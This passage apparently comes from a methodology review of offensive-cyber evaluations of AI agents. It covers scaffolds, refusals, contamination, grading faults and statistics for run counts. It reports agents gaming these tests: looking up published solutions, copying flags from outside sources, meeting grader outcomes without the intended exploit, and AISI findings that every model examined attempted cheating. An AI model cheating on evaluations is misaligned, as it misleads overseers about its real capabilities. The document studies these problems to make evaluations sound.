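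Claude's 61 is misleading for a different reason. All 39 of its failures followed errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which cut the responses off, and the scaffold didn't retry. Erdem first counted these errors as refusals, then corrected the mistake after checking the logs. The errors affected 42 runs, three of which succeeded anyway, so Claude succeeded in all 58 runs without an error. Those 58 may have been easier than average, since a longer run makes more requests and is more likely to hit an error. Still, nothing in the results suggests that Claude was less able than Gemini, although its headline score was 24 points lower.

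Even a study with one scaffold and one target may not hold everything else constant. In one such study, Qwen could see its entire history, while the other models saw only the opening messages and roughly the last five exchanges. Claude's word choices were more random because the software didn't set the level of randomness for Anthropic's models. The scaffold also intervened when a model repeated itself or stayed too long in one phase of the attack. Models that tend to repeat themselves would get more of this help than others, so the results describe each model with the scaffold's assistance.

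### Does the scaffold matter less as models improve?

Deng and colleagues argue that better models gain less from many scaffolds because those scaffolds make up for weaknesses of older models, such as short context windows and poor knowledge of security tools. They report that upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5 more than halved the gaps between agents.

Their data support a weaker version of this claim. The five agents scored 27% to 39% on XBOW with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The best agent's lead over the worst fell from 44% to 22.5% in relative terms, but only from 12 to 9 percentage points. The researchers write that the range narrowed on 13 practice machines, from 4–6 machines broken into with GPT-4o to 7–8 with GPT-5. But their results table also lists an agent called Cochise, which broke into four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the range widened from 4–6 to 4–8.

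Cochise also shows that a scaffold's value depends on the task. Its designers built it for Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions in many corporate networks. On an Active Directory test network, it compromised two of five machines with GPT-5, while the other agents compromised one each.

The scoring method may also make the agents look more alike than they are. Deng and colleagues report the best of three trials. In the study by Bouchari and colleagues, three scaffolds got the same score on that measure even though their successes ranged from 45 to 53 in 90 attempts.

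A direct test in another field contradicts the general claim. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds and five models on questions for general-purpose assistants. Before collecting data, Starace registered the prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The results showed the opposite, and on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds. The two models from other companies didn't show the same advantage, which suggests that model family mattered more than ability.

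Studies of software engineering report scaffold effects of different sizes. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that success rates differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to fortyfold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites much larger gaps in success, including a benchmark on which GPT-5 solved 46% of the tasks in a scaffold designed for software work and 12% in a general one. The choice of scaffolds may explain part of the difference between the two papers' findings, since good coding scaffolds may produce similar scores, while one that lacks something the task requires can lower a score drastically.

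The scaffold can also change which model appears best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely the rankings of the same models agree across different scaffolds. The estimated agreement was 0.85 for a test of reproducing scientific results and 0.15 for a test of web browsing, though the second figure is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577). The paper advises testing a model in several scaffolds when the aim is to measure the model itself. A company that has already chosen a model and scaffold to use together doesn't need to separate their effects, but it can't assume that the result will hold if it later replaces the model.

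### Sensitivity to smaller settings

The available studies show that changes much smaller than a new scaffold can also affect scores, but they have too few runs or too many complications to establish which settings are best.

Dhakal and colleagues, for example, replaced Codex's default prompt with each of two sets of security instructions. The average number of tasks solved fell from 70 to 61 with one and to 64 with the other, and both cost more. Part of the drop could be chance, because each version had only two passes and results on individual tasks varied widely between them. With the default prompt, Codex solved 22 tasks in only one of the two passes.

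Shao and colleagues varied the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words and how long its responses can be. One change to the maximum response length cut GPT-4.1's score from 20 tasks to 10. Claude 4 Sonnet got its best score, 38, with the default settings in all three comparisons. If the researchers used the same default run as the reference point each time, one lucky run could make the defaults look best in all three.

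Claims about individual components of a scaffold need similar care. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) added five features, such as shared memory and adaptive planning, to three agents. They report that each feature raised the share of subtasks completed by between 4 and 27 percentage points. But for every agent, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. AutoAttacker, for example, starts at 25.9% and gains 12.3, 15.6, 14.1, 27.1 and 5.0 points. Five separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce that total for all three agents. The researchers may have added the features one after another until the agent completed every subtask. In that case, each feature's gain depends on the order in which they were added, just as VulnBot's scaffold added 12 points before the model upgrade and 3 points after it.

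## What can make a score too low or too high?

A score is too low when something other than a lack of skill stops the agent, such as a refusal or an overloaded server. One model scored 9% on Cybench when it refused most attempts, and 87% two weeks later. A score is too high when the agent gets the flag without doing the hacking that the designers wanted to measure. In a study that traced how agents obtained their flags, about one in six flags came from neither an attack nor verified reasoning.

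### Refusals and account status

In the Cybench runs that Kassianik and colleagues used to compare costs, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using a single tool. The researchers treat its 0% score as the effect of a policy filter, not as evidence that the model lacks ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and scored 9.4%. After their account passed the first tier of OpenAI's Trusted Verification around 20 July 2026, the researchers reran the three GPT-5.6 models, and Sol scored 87.2%.

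| Model | Refusals in first run | Successes in first run | Success rate, refusals counted as failures | Success rate, refusals left out | Success rate in later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 77 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 93 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0 | 0% | undefined | not run |

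Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures, while *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test for agents, leaves refused runs out of its pass rate. Sol would score near zero under the first rule and perfectly under the second, and neither figure was close to its later score. Counting refusals as failures shows what the account holder got, whereas leaving them out shows only how the model did on the attempts it accepted, which may have been easier.

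If S is the number of successes, R the number of refusals and N the number of attempts, the success rate without refusals would have been somewhere between

S / N and (S + R) / N

This range is 79.5% to 88.0% for Luna but 9.4% to 100% for Sol, so the first run provided very little information about Sol's ability.

Luna's later score of 72.6% is below its range, so a change in refusals can't explain it. Scores on the researchers' defensive test also fell, from 91.4% to 78.8% for Sol and by similar amounts for Terra and Luna, even though none of the three had refused any defensive questions in the first run. Something else may therefore have changed between the runs, though chance could account for part of the difference. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole change to verification, because the run date and possible changes in OpenAI's systems could also have affected the scores,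 and their logs don't record the account's status.

Fewer refusals almost certainly explain most of Sol's improvement. It succeeded in 102 of its 117 later attempts, so refusals can have caused at most 15 failures, compared with 106 before. But the runs can't show whether refusals fell because of verification or because OpenAI had changed its filters in the meantime.

Refusals can also be hard to detect. Kassianik and colleagues' software ended an attempt as soon as the provider reported a block, or the agent gave a response that used no tool and contained an apology or a phrase about policy or inability. An agent that only said it was stuck could trigger this rule. A scanner described in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) instead separates complete refusals from partial ones, in which the agent refuses but then continues working.

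Other refusals look like wrong answers. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 logs from models released between February 2024 and May 2025. One model typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of those attempts, so AISI couldn't tell whether it could solve those tasks. Other models made what AISI calls soft refusals, working for a while and then declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help.

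### Provider failures and broken tasks

A provider's servers can fail in the middle of an attempt, as they did in 39 of Claude's failed runs in Erdem's study. Kassianik and colleagues recorded six such failures for MiniMax M3 on Cybench, including four timeouts, and counted them all as task failures. Leaving these attempts out would raise the model's score from 76.5% to about 81%. The researchers keep them because they want to measure the model and its provider as one system, which suits a customer who depends on both.

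In the same study, some other faults led to reruns instead. Its log for GPT-5.5 lists three runs that failed because of usage quotas, followed by a successful one. A fault lowers the score only if the failed run stays in the results rather than being replaced by a rerun.

Broken tasks lower every model's score. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, found faults in 26 of 206 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, including missing files and incorrect local settings. If all 26 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 87%. A missing tool also lowers the scores of agents that try to use it, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* includes a scanner for commands that the sandbox doesn't recognise. Mistakes in the instructions can affect scores too. In some of the runs behind AISI's *Incident Report*, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

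### Safeguards on or off

Tests with the safeguards off, such as AISI's, show what a model could do if its safeguards failed or a trusted user had access without them. A test of the public product measures the model and its safeguards together, which is what matters when judging what an ordinary account holder could do. A low score on the public product doesn't show that the underlying model lacks the skill, because the safeguards may have caused it.

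According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Mythos 5 is available to a small group of trusted partners without the relevant safeguards, and Anthropic uses it to measure underlying capability. Fable 5 is the public version. When its filters detect cyber work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

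Yet in the Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues, Opus 4.8 solved about three quarters of the challenges and Fable 5 solved none. The older model apparently didn't take over. So even tests of the public version can give very different results, depending on what happens after the safeguards intervene.

Testing models with their safeguards on or off can reverse a ranking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with closed US models whose safeguards were off. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the offensive tasks. In Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench runs, which used the models as their providers offered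 them, Kimi K3 scored 86.3%, compared with Sol's original 9.4%. The US models may be better at hacking, but an ordinary user wouldn't necessarily have got more hacking help from them.

### How agents actually obtained their flags

A broken test can also make a score too high. In one InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed to examine. It described the challenge as well known and produced the correct flag without running the program. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution online, which contained the flag. Ordinary scoring counts both runs as successes.

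Both cases come from *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, published in August 2026. The researchers ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks: InterCode-CTF, Cybench, CTFTiny and a set from Hack The Box, a hacking practice site. Every model used the D-CIPHER agent, with a cap of $3 per attempt. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the steps in each log. People then reviewed the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in a model's reasoning. The main results use Claude's labels and cover 1,056 flags:

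| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack that is visible in the log | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, with no visible attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed it, found it leaked in the run's own context, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The researchers call the last three groups, which make up 16.2% of the flags, unsupported. Most of these are exposed flags, so poorly hidden flags appear to be a bigger problem than memory or internet searches. But finding an exposed flag isn't always a shortcut, because reading the right file may be the intended solution to a very easy puzzle. The researchers accept that even a human reviewer can't always tell the difference.

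To test the labels, security researchers judged 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. Their judgments matched 93.5% of the visible-attack labels and 86.7% of the exposed-flag labels. These percentages are consistent with 72 of 77 cases and 13 of 15, so the check on exposed flags appears to rest on only 15 cases.

The 17 remembered or looked-up flags are also a poor measure of contamination, because the study cannot detect when a model has remembered a method. If a model read a solution in training and then carries out the same attack, the log shows a real attack, and the flag is counted in the first row of the table.

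Counting only visible attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. This overstates the problem, because it also removes the 115 flags that agents had legitimately worked out. Restoring them would cut the average fall to about 12 points. The stricter scoring also changed the order of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, where 1 would mean no change, and close to zero on the Hack The Box tasks.

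The share of unsupported flags ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. Agents also did badly on Cybench, with a median success rate of 36% across the six models. GPT-5.5 reached 94% in the runs by Kassianik and colleagues, which used a different scaffold and a lower cap. A faulty setup might explain part of both the low success rate and the high share of unsupported flags. If agents often couldn't reach their targets, as in the Opus 4.8 run, they could have got flags only through shortcuts, which would lower the success rate and raise the unsupported share.

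Removing a few bad challenges wouldn't solve the problem, because 40.3% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved had both visible attacks and other routes to the flag. A simple keyword check of the command that revealed the flag didn't help either. It marked similar shares of real attacks (28.2%) and unsupported flags (29.0%) as suspicious, so a person or another model has to read the whole log.

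### Memory, the internet and faulty graders

Lee and colleagues ran three models in two agents on NYU CTF Bench, whose tasks date from 2017 to 2023, and on five live competitions in 2025. With three attempts per task, the average success rate was 14.4% on the benchmark and 6.3% in the competitions. The live tasks were new, so their solutions couldn't have been in the models' training data, but the tasks may also have been harder. The competitions' difficulty ratings were broadly similar, though the researchers consider them too coarse to settle the question. The three models, all now old, ranked in the same order on both sets of tasks.

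The researchers also told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the assignment, and the number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers see this drop as a sign of contamination, but the instruction also told the models to rely only on their own reasoning, which may have discouraged them from using ordinary security knowledge.

Internet access had a clearer effect. When Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. That is about 62 more successes across three models and 180 tasks. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. Copying could therefore explain the whole gain, although the agent might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

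A score can be too high because the agent found the answer during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination, to distinguish it from contamination of the training data. It can affect even a task written after the model's training ended. In its older Cybench logs, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution and one in which o3 did. In other cases, agents found a flag that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file, so blocking internet access isn't always enough.

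AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined cheated in some of its cyber runs. It defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

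These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much cheating inflated any score. AISI reviews logs by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results. Guessing flags, for example, rarely works. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench logs tried it on at least one task, and none succeeded.

Faulty graders are a more serious problem. CVE-Bench's grader checks only the outcome, not which vulnerability the agent used. On CAISI's private version of the benchmark, several models produced the required outcome without using the intended vulnerability. GPT-4o, for instance, overloaded a server, which had a real effect on the target but isn't evidence that the model could exploit the intended vulnerability.

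### What each control can rule out

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer without tools or evidence | A low score makes it unlikely that the model can simply recall or guess the answers | Whether the model remembers a method that it can use only with tools |
| Use a new random flag for every attempt | Success from a remembered or published flag | Remembered or published methods |
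| Rewrite a task's code but keep the same weakness | Success that depends on recognising the exact code | Remembered methods, and whether the new code is harder to analyse |
| Use new tasks | Training on those tasks and their solutions | Whether the new tasks are harder |
| Block the internet | Looking up solutions during the test | Memory, and answers left in the sandbox |
| Review the logs | Shortcuts that reviewers recognise | Shortcuts they miss, and memory that leaves no trace |

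As a control on BOTS v1, their defensive test, Kassianik and colleagues asked six models the questions without the security logs, the internet or any other tools. In a second version, the models also received official answers to earlier questions in the investigation.

| Model | Full agent | Question only | Question and earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% | 74.8% |
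| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% | 18.9% |

Three models earned about half the points without access to any evidence. They may have seen the answers in training or worked some out from the wording of the questions, but the question-only test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Subtracting the question-only score from the full score could understate a model's skill, because Opus 4.8, for example, might have found many of the same answers in the logs. Fable 5, however, scored only 14.6% without tools and 88.4% with them, so most of its points probably came from the investigation.

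The same check would work on a hacking test. The evaluator would give the model only the task description and ask for the flag. Flags are usually too long and arbitrary to deduce from a description, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the flag was in the model's training data. A wrong answer would be less informative, because the model might still have memorized how to solve the task.

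In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar and Coppock (2026) altered the code of Cybench and InterCode tasks without changing how they could be exploited, then tested 13 model configurations. Renaming parts of the code and inserting extra code made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't relying on an exact match with code they had seen before. Combining changes and disguising the code more heavily both lowered scores. The researchers attribute this to the more sophisticated tool use those versions required, so the drop isn't clear evidence of memorisation.

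Controls meant to keep scores from being too high can also make them too low. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that agents on cyber tasks have legitimate reasons to go online, such as installing software and reading documentation. CAISI therefore lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites in these tests, instead of blocking the internet completely.

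CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench also prohibited agents from looking up any further information about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download and read the target's source code. A model that obeyed the rule would have been at a disadvantage against one that ignored it. The new instructions allow agents to inspect the source code but not to look up published analyses or exploits. CAISI also warns agents in these instructions that an attempt will fail if they produce the required result without exploiting the specified vulnerability.

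## How many runs are needed, and can others repeat the result?

The number of runs needed depends mostly on how many tasks the test contains. With dozens of tasks, about five runs of each provide much of the benefit of repetition, and adding new tasks may then improve precision more than adding runs. On a single cyber range, ten runs can't reliably distinguish a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. Outsiders often can't repeat a published result at all, because the tasks are private or the model has changed.

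### Why identical settings give different outcomes

A model's word choices are partly random, so a small early difference can lead an agent to a different plan. In Erdem's 100 runs of GPT-4o-mini against the same three services, the agent followed 98 different sequences of attack phases. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the same randomness setting, followed 48.

Evaluators can reduce the randomness in a model's outputs, but some variation remains. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering, cites evidence that outputs vary even under settings meant to prevent it, and that this can change the ranking of models. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) adds that commercial providers seldom guarantee a fixed seed, the number that would make a model's random choices repeatable. The randomness setting can also affect scores. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, more randomness lowered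 one model's success rate and made little difference to the other's.

Some variation comes from outside the model. Happe and Cito point out that real exploits can fail by chance or crash the target. Providers' servers are also less reliable at some times than at others. In Erdem's study, Claude Sonnet 4 broke into the web service in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, as server errors became more common. The usual statistical intervals assume that runs are independent, so they don't account for this kind of drift. Alternating between models, instead of testing each in one block, would at least spread the periods of unreliable service among them.

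Agents' results on hacking tasks vary a lot between runs. In the national institutes' joint exercise, one model had mixed results on 45 of 79 InterCode tasks, solving them in some attempts but not in others. The other model had mixed results on 39. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) criticises security benchmarks for usually reporting a single run or an average, which hides this variation.

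### What ten runs on one range can show

In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The observed success rates are 60% and 30%, but another ten attempts could easily give different numbers. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate might plausibly be from the observed one. (If evaluators repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.)

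The Wilson interval is a common choice when there are few runs. If p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, then

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 successes in 10 runs, this gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. For 3 in 10, it gives about 11% to 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%.

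The intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap heavily, but overlap alone doesn't show whether two rates differ. Under Fisher's exact test, which compares the rates directly, two equally able models would split the nine successes at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is more able.

If the true rates were 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 42 runs would cost about $3,600. Recording how many steps each run completed, as AISI does, is a cheaper way to get more information.

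A single success can also produce a misleading headline. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports one completion in ten attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 40%. If Kimi K3's true completion rate is 10%, another ten attempts would produce no completions about 35% of the time. The article gives the count, but someone who read only the title would not know how rare the success was.

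### Variation between runs and variation between tasks

Ten runs on The Last Ones measure how reliably a model completes that range, but more runs wouldn't show how it would do on a different network. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks because it has so few ranges.

NIST is the US standards agency that houses CAISI, and its *New Report* (2026) separates two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The same score usually measures benchmark accuracy more precisely, because its estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the designers happened to include.

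Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, express the uncertainty in a score as

variance of the score = (B + W / R) / N

N is the number of tasks and R the number of runs per task. B measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the W part of the variance, while more tasks reduce both parts. If the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the test, B drops out and the variance is W / (R × N).

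Two invented suites of 40 tasks show the difference. An agent averages 50% on each, and the evaluator runs every task five times. The table gives the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, in percentage points:

| Suite | Standard error for these 40 tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the agent always solves 20 tasks and never solves the others | 0 | 7.9 |
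| Coin-toss: the agent solves every task half the time | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With one run per task, the standard error when generalizing to similar tasks would be 7.9 points on both suites. Four more runs per task would greatly reduce it on the coin-toss suite but leave it unchanged on the fixed one.

Zhou and colleagues measured where real tests fall between these extremes. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 coding problems, and on about 80% of the problems a model either passed every time or failed every time. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the intervals for similar problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. They also calculated that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for similar problems, and about twice as wide for the 99 problems themselves.

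*SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their authority, supports the same conclusion. Across five runs of the full benchmark, single runs differed from the five-run mean by an average of 3.0 percentage points. The choice of scenarios added more uncertainty than the variation between runs.

Repeated runs are probably more useful for hacking tasks than for coding problems. The models in the joint exercise had mixed results on about half of the InterCode tasks, compared with about a fifth of the coding problems in Zhou and colleagues' study. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the joint exercise used up to ten attempts per task, and more attempts give more chances for a mixed result. But an agent makes many more decisions in a hacking task than a model does when it writes one program, so its results should vary more between runs.

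### Comparing two models task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task, in a paired comparison, instead of comparing only their totals. This helps because some tasks are hard for every model, and those tasks add noise to both totals without helping to determine which model is better.

Suppose that model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50. These invented results have the same totals but support different conclusions:

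| Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | A's lead in percentage points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 10 (3 to 17) |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 (−4 to 24) |

In the top row, the models disagree on 14 tasks and A wins 12 of them, so A is very likely better on tasks of this kind. In the bottom row, they disagree on 50 tasks and A wins 30, which could be luck. A reader who knows only the totals can't tell these cases apart.

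Paired comparisons can still fail to separate models of similar ability. Zhou and colleagues used them to compare neighbouring models in a ranking of 16, and 12 of the 15 comparisons showed no clear difference. The method also doesn't help with a single range, because there are no other tasks to pair.

### How many runs to make

In the joint exercise, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, with no significant difference between five attempts and ten. This fits the formula above, because the uncertainty that remains after several repeats comes mainly from the choice of tasks.

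Erdem, who used a single target, recommends at least 30 runs per model. That many runs give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between success rates of 75% and 35%, and smaller differences need closer to 100 runs. This is compatible with making only five attempts per task when there are many tasks, because five attempts at each of 79 tasks give 395 in total. If half the runs on a single target succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 24–76% after ten runs, 33–67% after 30 and 40–60% after 100.

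An evaluator with a fixed sum of money has to choose between more runs and more tasks. Using their coding data, Zhou and colleagues estimate the best number of runs per task as

R ≈ 0.53 × √(cost of a new task / cost of one run)

If a new task costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is about five. Cyber ranges can take months to build, which favours repeating runs over adding tasks, and the best number would be higher if hacking results vary more between runs than the coding results did. The 0.53 applies only to that set of coding problems, but two or three trial runs of each task are enough for a rough estimate of the equivalent figure for another test.

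The number of runs can vary by task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool that ends testing once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and continues where the result is still uncertain. In AISI's trials, it cut the planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics and science questions. The reduction also depends on how many runs the evaluator had planned, so an evaluation with only five runs per task has much less to cut.

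Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. An evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row to rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence. A handful of failures is therefore very weak evidence that an agent lacks an ability that would be dangerous even if it worked only once in a hundred attempts.

### Why one success in several runs is a different score

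Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is higher than the single-run score whenever results vary between runs, by an amount that depends on the tasks. Both invented suites above have a single-run score of 50%. Pass@5 is also 50% on the fixed suite, because repeats never change the outcome, but it is about 97% on the coin-toss suite. Calculating pass@k therefore requires the results for each task, not just the suite's average score.

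Single-run success rates and pass@5 shouldn't share a table column, because mixing them can reverse a ranking. If GPT-5.5's true success rate on The Last Ones is 30%, its pass@5 is about 83%. Listing that figure beside Mythos Preview's single-run score of 60% would put the less successful model well ahead. Reporting pass@5 for both models would narrow the gap between them, since a 60% success rate gives a pass@5 of 99%. Pass@5 is also no more certain than the success rate it is calculated from. GPT-5.5's interval of 11% to 60% corresponds to a pass@5 between 43% and 99%.

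The number of tasks solved at least once over several runs, called the union, has the same problem. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 XBOW tasks in each of two runs but 81 across both. Adding runs can raise the union but never lower it, so it is comparable only between models with the same number of runs.

Models being compared don't always get the same number of runs. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April 2026, it gave the model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, but several older models had only five runs at that budget. A model with a true success rate of 20% would complete the range at least once in 67% of five-run tests and 89% of ten-run tests. AISI instead compared the average number of steps completed, which doesn't rise just because a model has more runs.

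*ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, separately reports the average single-run score, pass@3 and the share of tasks solved in all three runs. The last measure is useful to a security team that needs an agent to work every time.

### What researchers did up to 2025

Happe and Cito's survey of research practice up to May 2025 covers 19 papers with 18 testbeds, the sets of targets used to test agents. The testbeds had 1 to 200 tasks (median 15), and the researchers tested 1 to 10 models (median 3).

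Across the surveyed papers, the median number of runs per model was five. The survey's text gives a range of one to six, but its table includes a paper with ten runs and gives no number for four others. About half of the papers specified how long a run could last. Every paper reported success rates, but only about half counted tokens, and six tracked progress through intermediate steps.

Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model and a limit of at least 32 steps. They base both numbers on averages in the papers they reviewed, so the recommendation reflects common practice rather than how many runs a precise result needs. On a single target, five successes in five runs would be compatible with a true success rate of 57%. A limit of 32 steps is low by current standards, since some newer tests allow 300 turns.

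The number of runs has varied widely in 2026, from two passes through the XBOW tasks (Dhakal and colleagues) to 100 runs per model on one target (Erdem). AISI makes five attempts at each short task and ten at each range.

The survey also found that several testbeds researchers had built themselves were poorly documented. According to its text, only one of six was publicly available, and three had only coarse descriptions, such as the types of attack they included. Its table, however, lists more of them as released and only two as coarsely described. Without the targets or a detailed description of them, nobody else can run the same test.

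### What stops others from repeating a result

Even a well-documented test may be impossible to repeat if the model has changed. Erdem warns that providers can update a model's weights or safety training without telling users, and they can also withdraw the model. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, because a provider can't alter or retire a copy that somebody else has saved.

One name can also cover several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its development. In April, one checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed Cooling Tower, a range the earlier one had failed, in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six could be chance, but AISI reports stronger cyber results for the newer checkpoint overall and notes that large improvements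 don't always come with a new release. Anyone trying to reproduce a Mythos Preview result therefore needs to know which checkpoint produced it.

The test environment can change too. Happe and Cito note that commercial hacking-practice sites don't guarantee that a target will keep the same software versions, and that Hack The Box offers its retired machines only to premium accounts. Small differences can arise even within one study. Erdem tested two models on one cloud machine and two on a replacement built from the same configuration. In all but two of the 400 runs, a scanning tool also reused data saved during earlier runs. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and didn't change the number of turns, but a tool that saved more data could have given later runs a real advantage.

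When a test can't be rerun, complete logs let others check how the researchers interpreted its results. Server errors had been miscounted as refusals, and Erdem could correct this only because the logs included the original error messages. All 400 logs are now public, along with the software and the target's configuration.

Consistent practices for reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026.

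### The case for keeping tasks private

AISI and Irregular keep many of their tasks private, which prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. They do so with good reason, because publishing a task exposes it to contamination and a replacement is expensive to build. NIST has taken the same approach in a programme it launched in July 2026, which tests models on data that their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

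However, keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Lee and colleagues could find 26 faulty tasks in NYU CTF Bench because the benchmark was public. With a private test, outsiders have to trust the evaluator to find such faults.

Sharing the tasks with another trusted institution can reduce this problem without making them public. For example, UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly, although two separate assessments would be a stronger check. For decisions about dangerous abilities, the best compromise seems to be private tasks that a second institution can run independently, because a public test may stop measuring ability when the result matters most.

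Designers who publish their tasks can make them harder to memorise. Happe and Cito suggest changing details such as usernames, passwords and file paths each time somebody sets up the test. They also recommend adding canaries, distinctive strings that help researchers detect whether a benchmark is in a model's training data.

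## What should a report state so that results can be compared?

A report should state everything that could have changed the score: the exact model, the scaffold, the tasks, the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. The success rate depends on all of these, so comparing two rates shows a difference between models only if everything else matches. Cybench results often come from setups that don't match. Two 2026 studies tested nearly the same models on it, and the median score in one was about half that in the other.

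### Writing down the configuration

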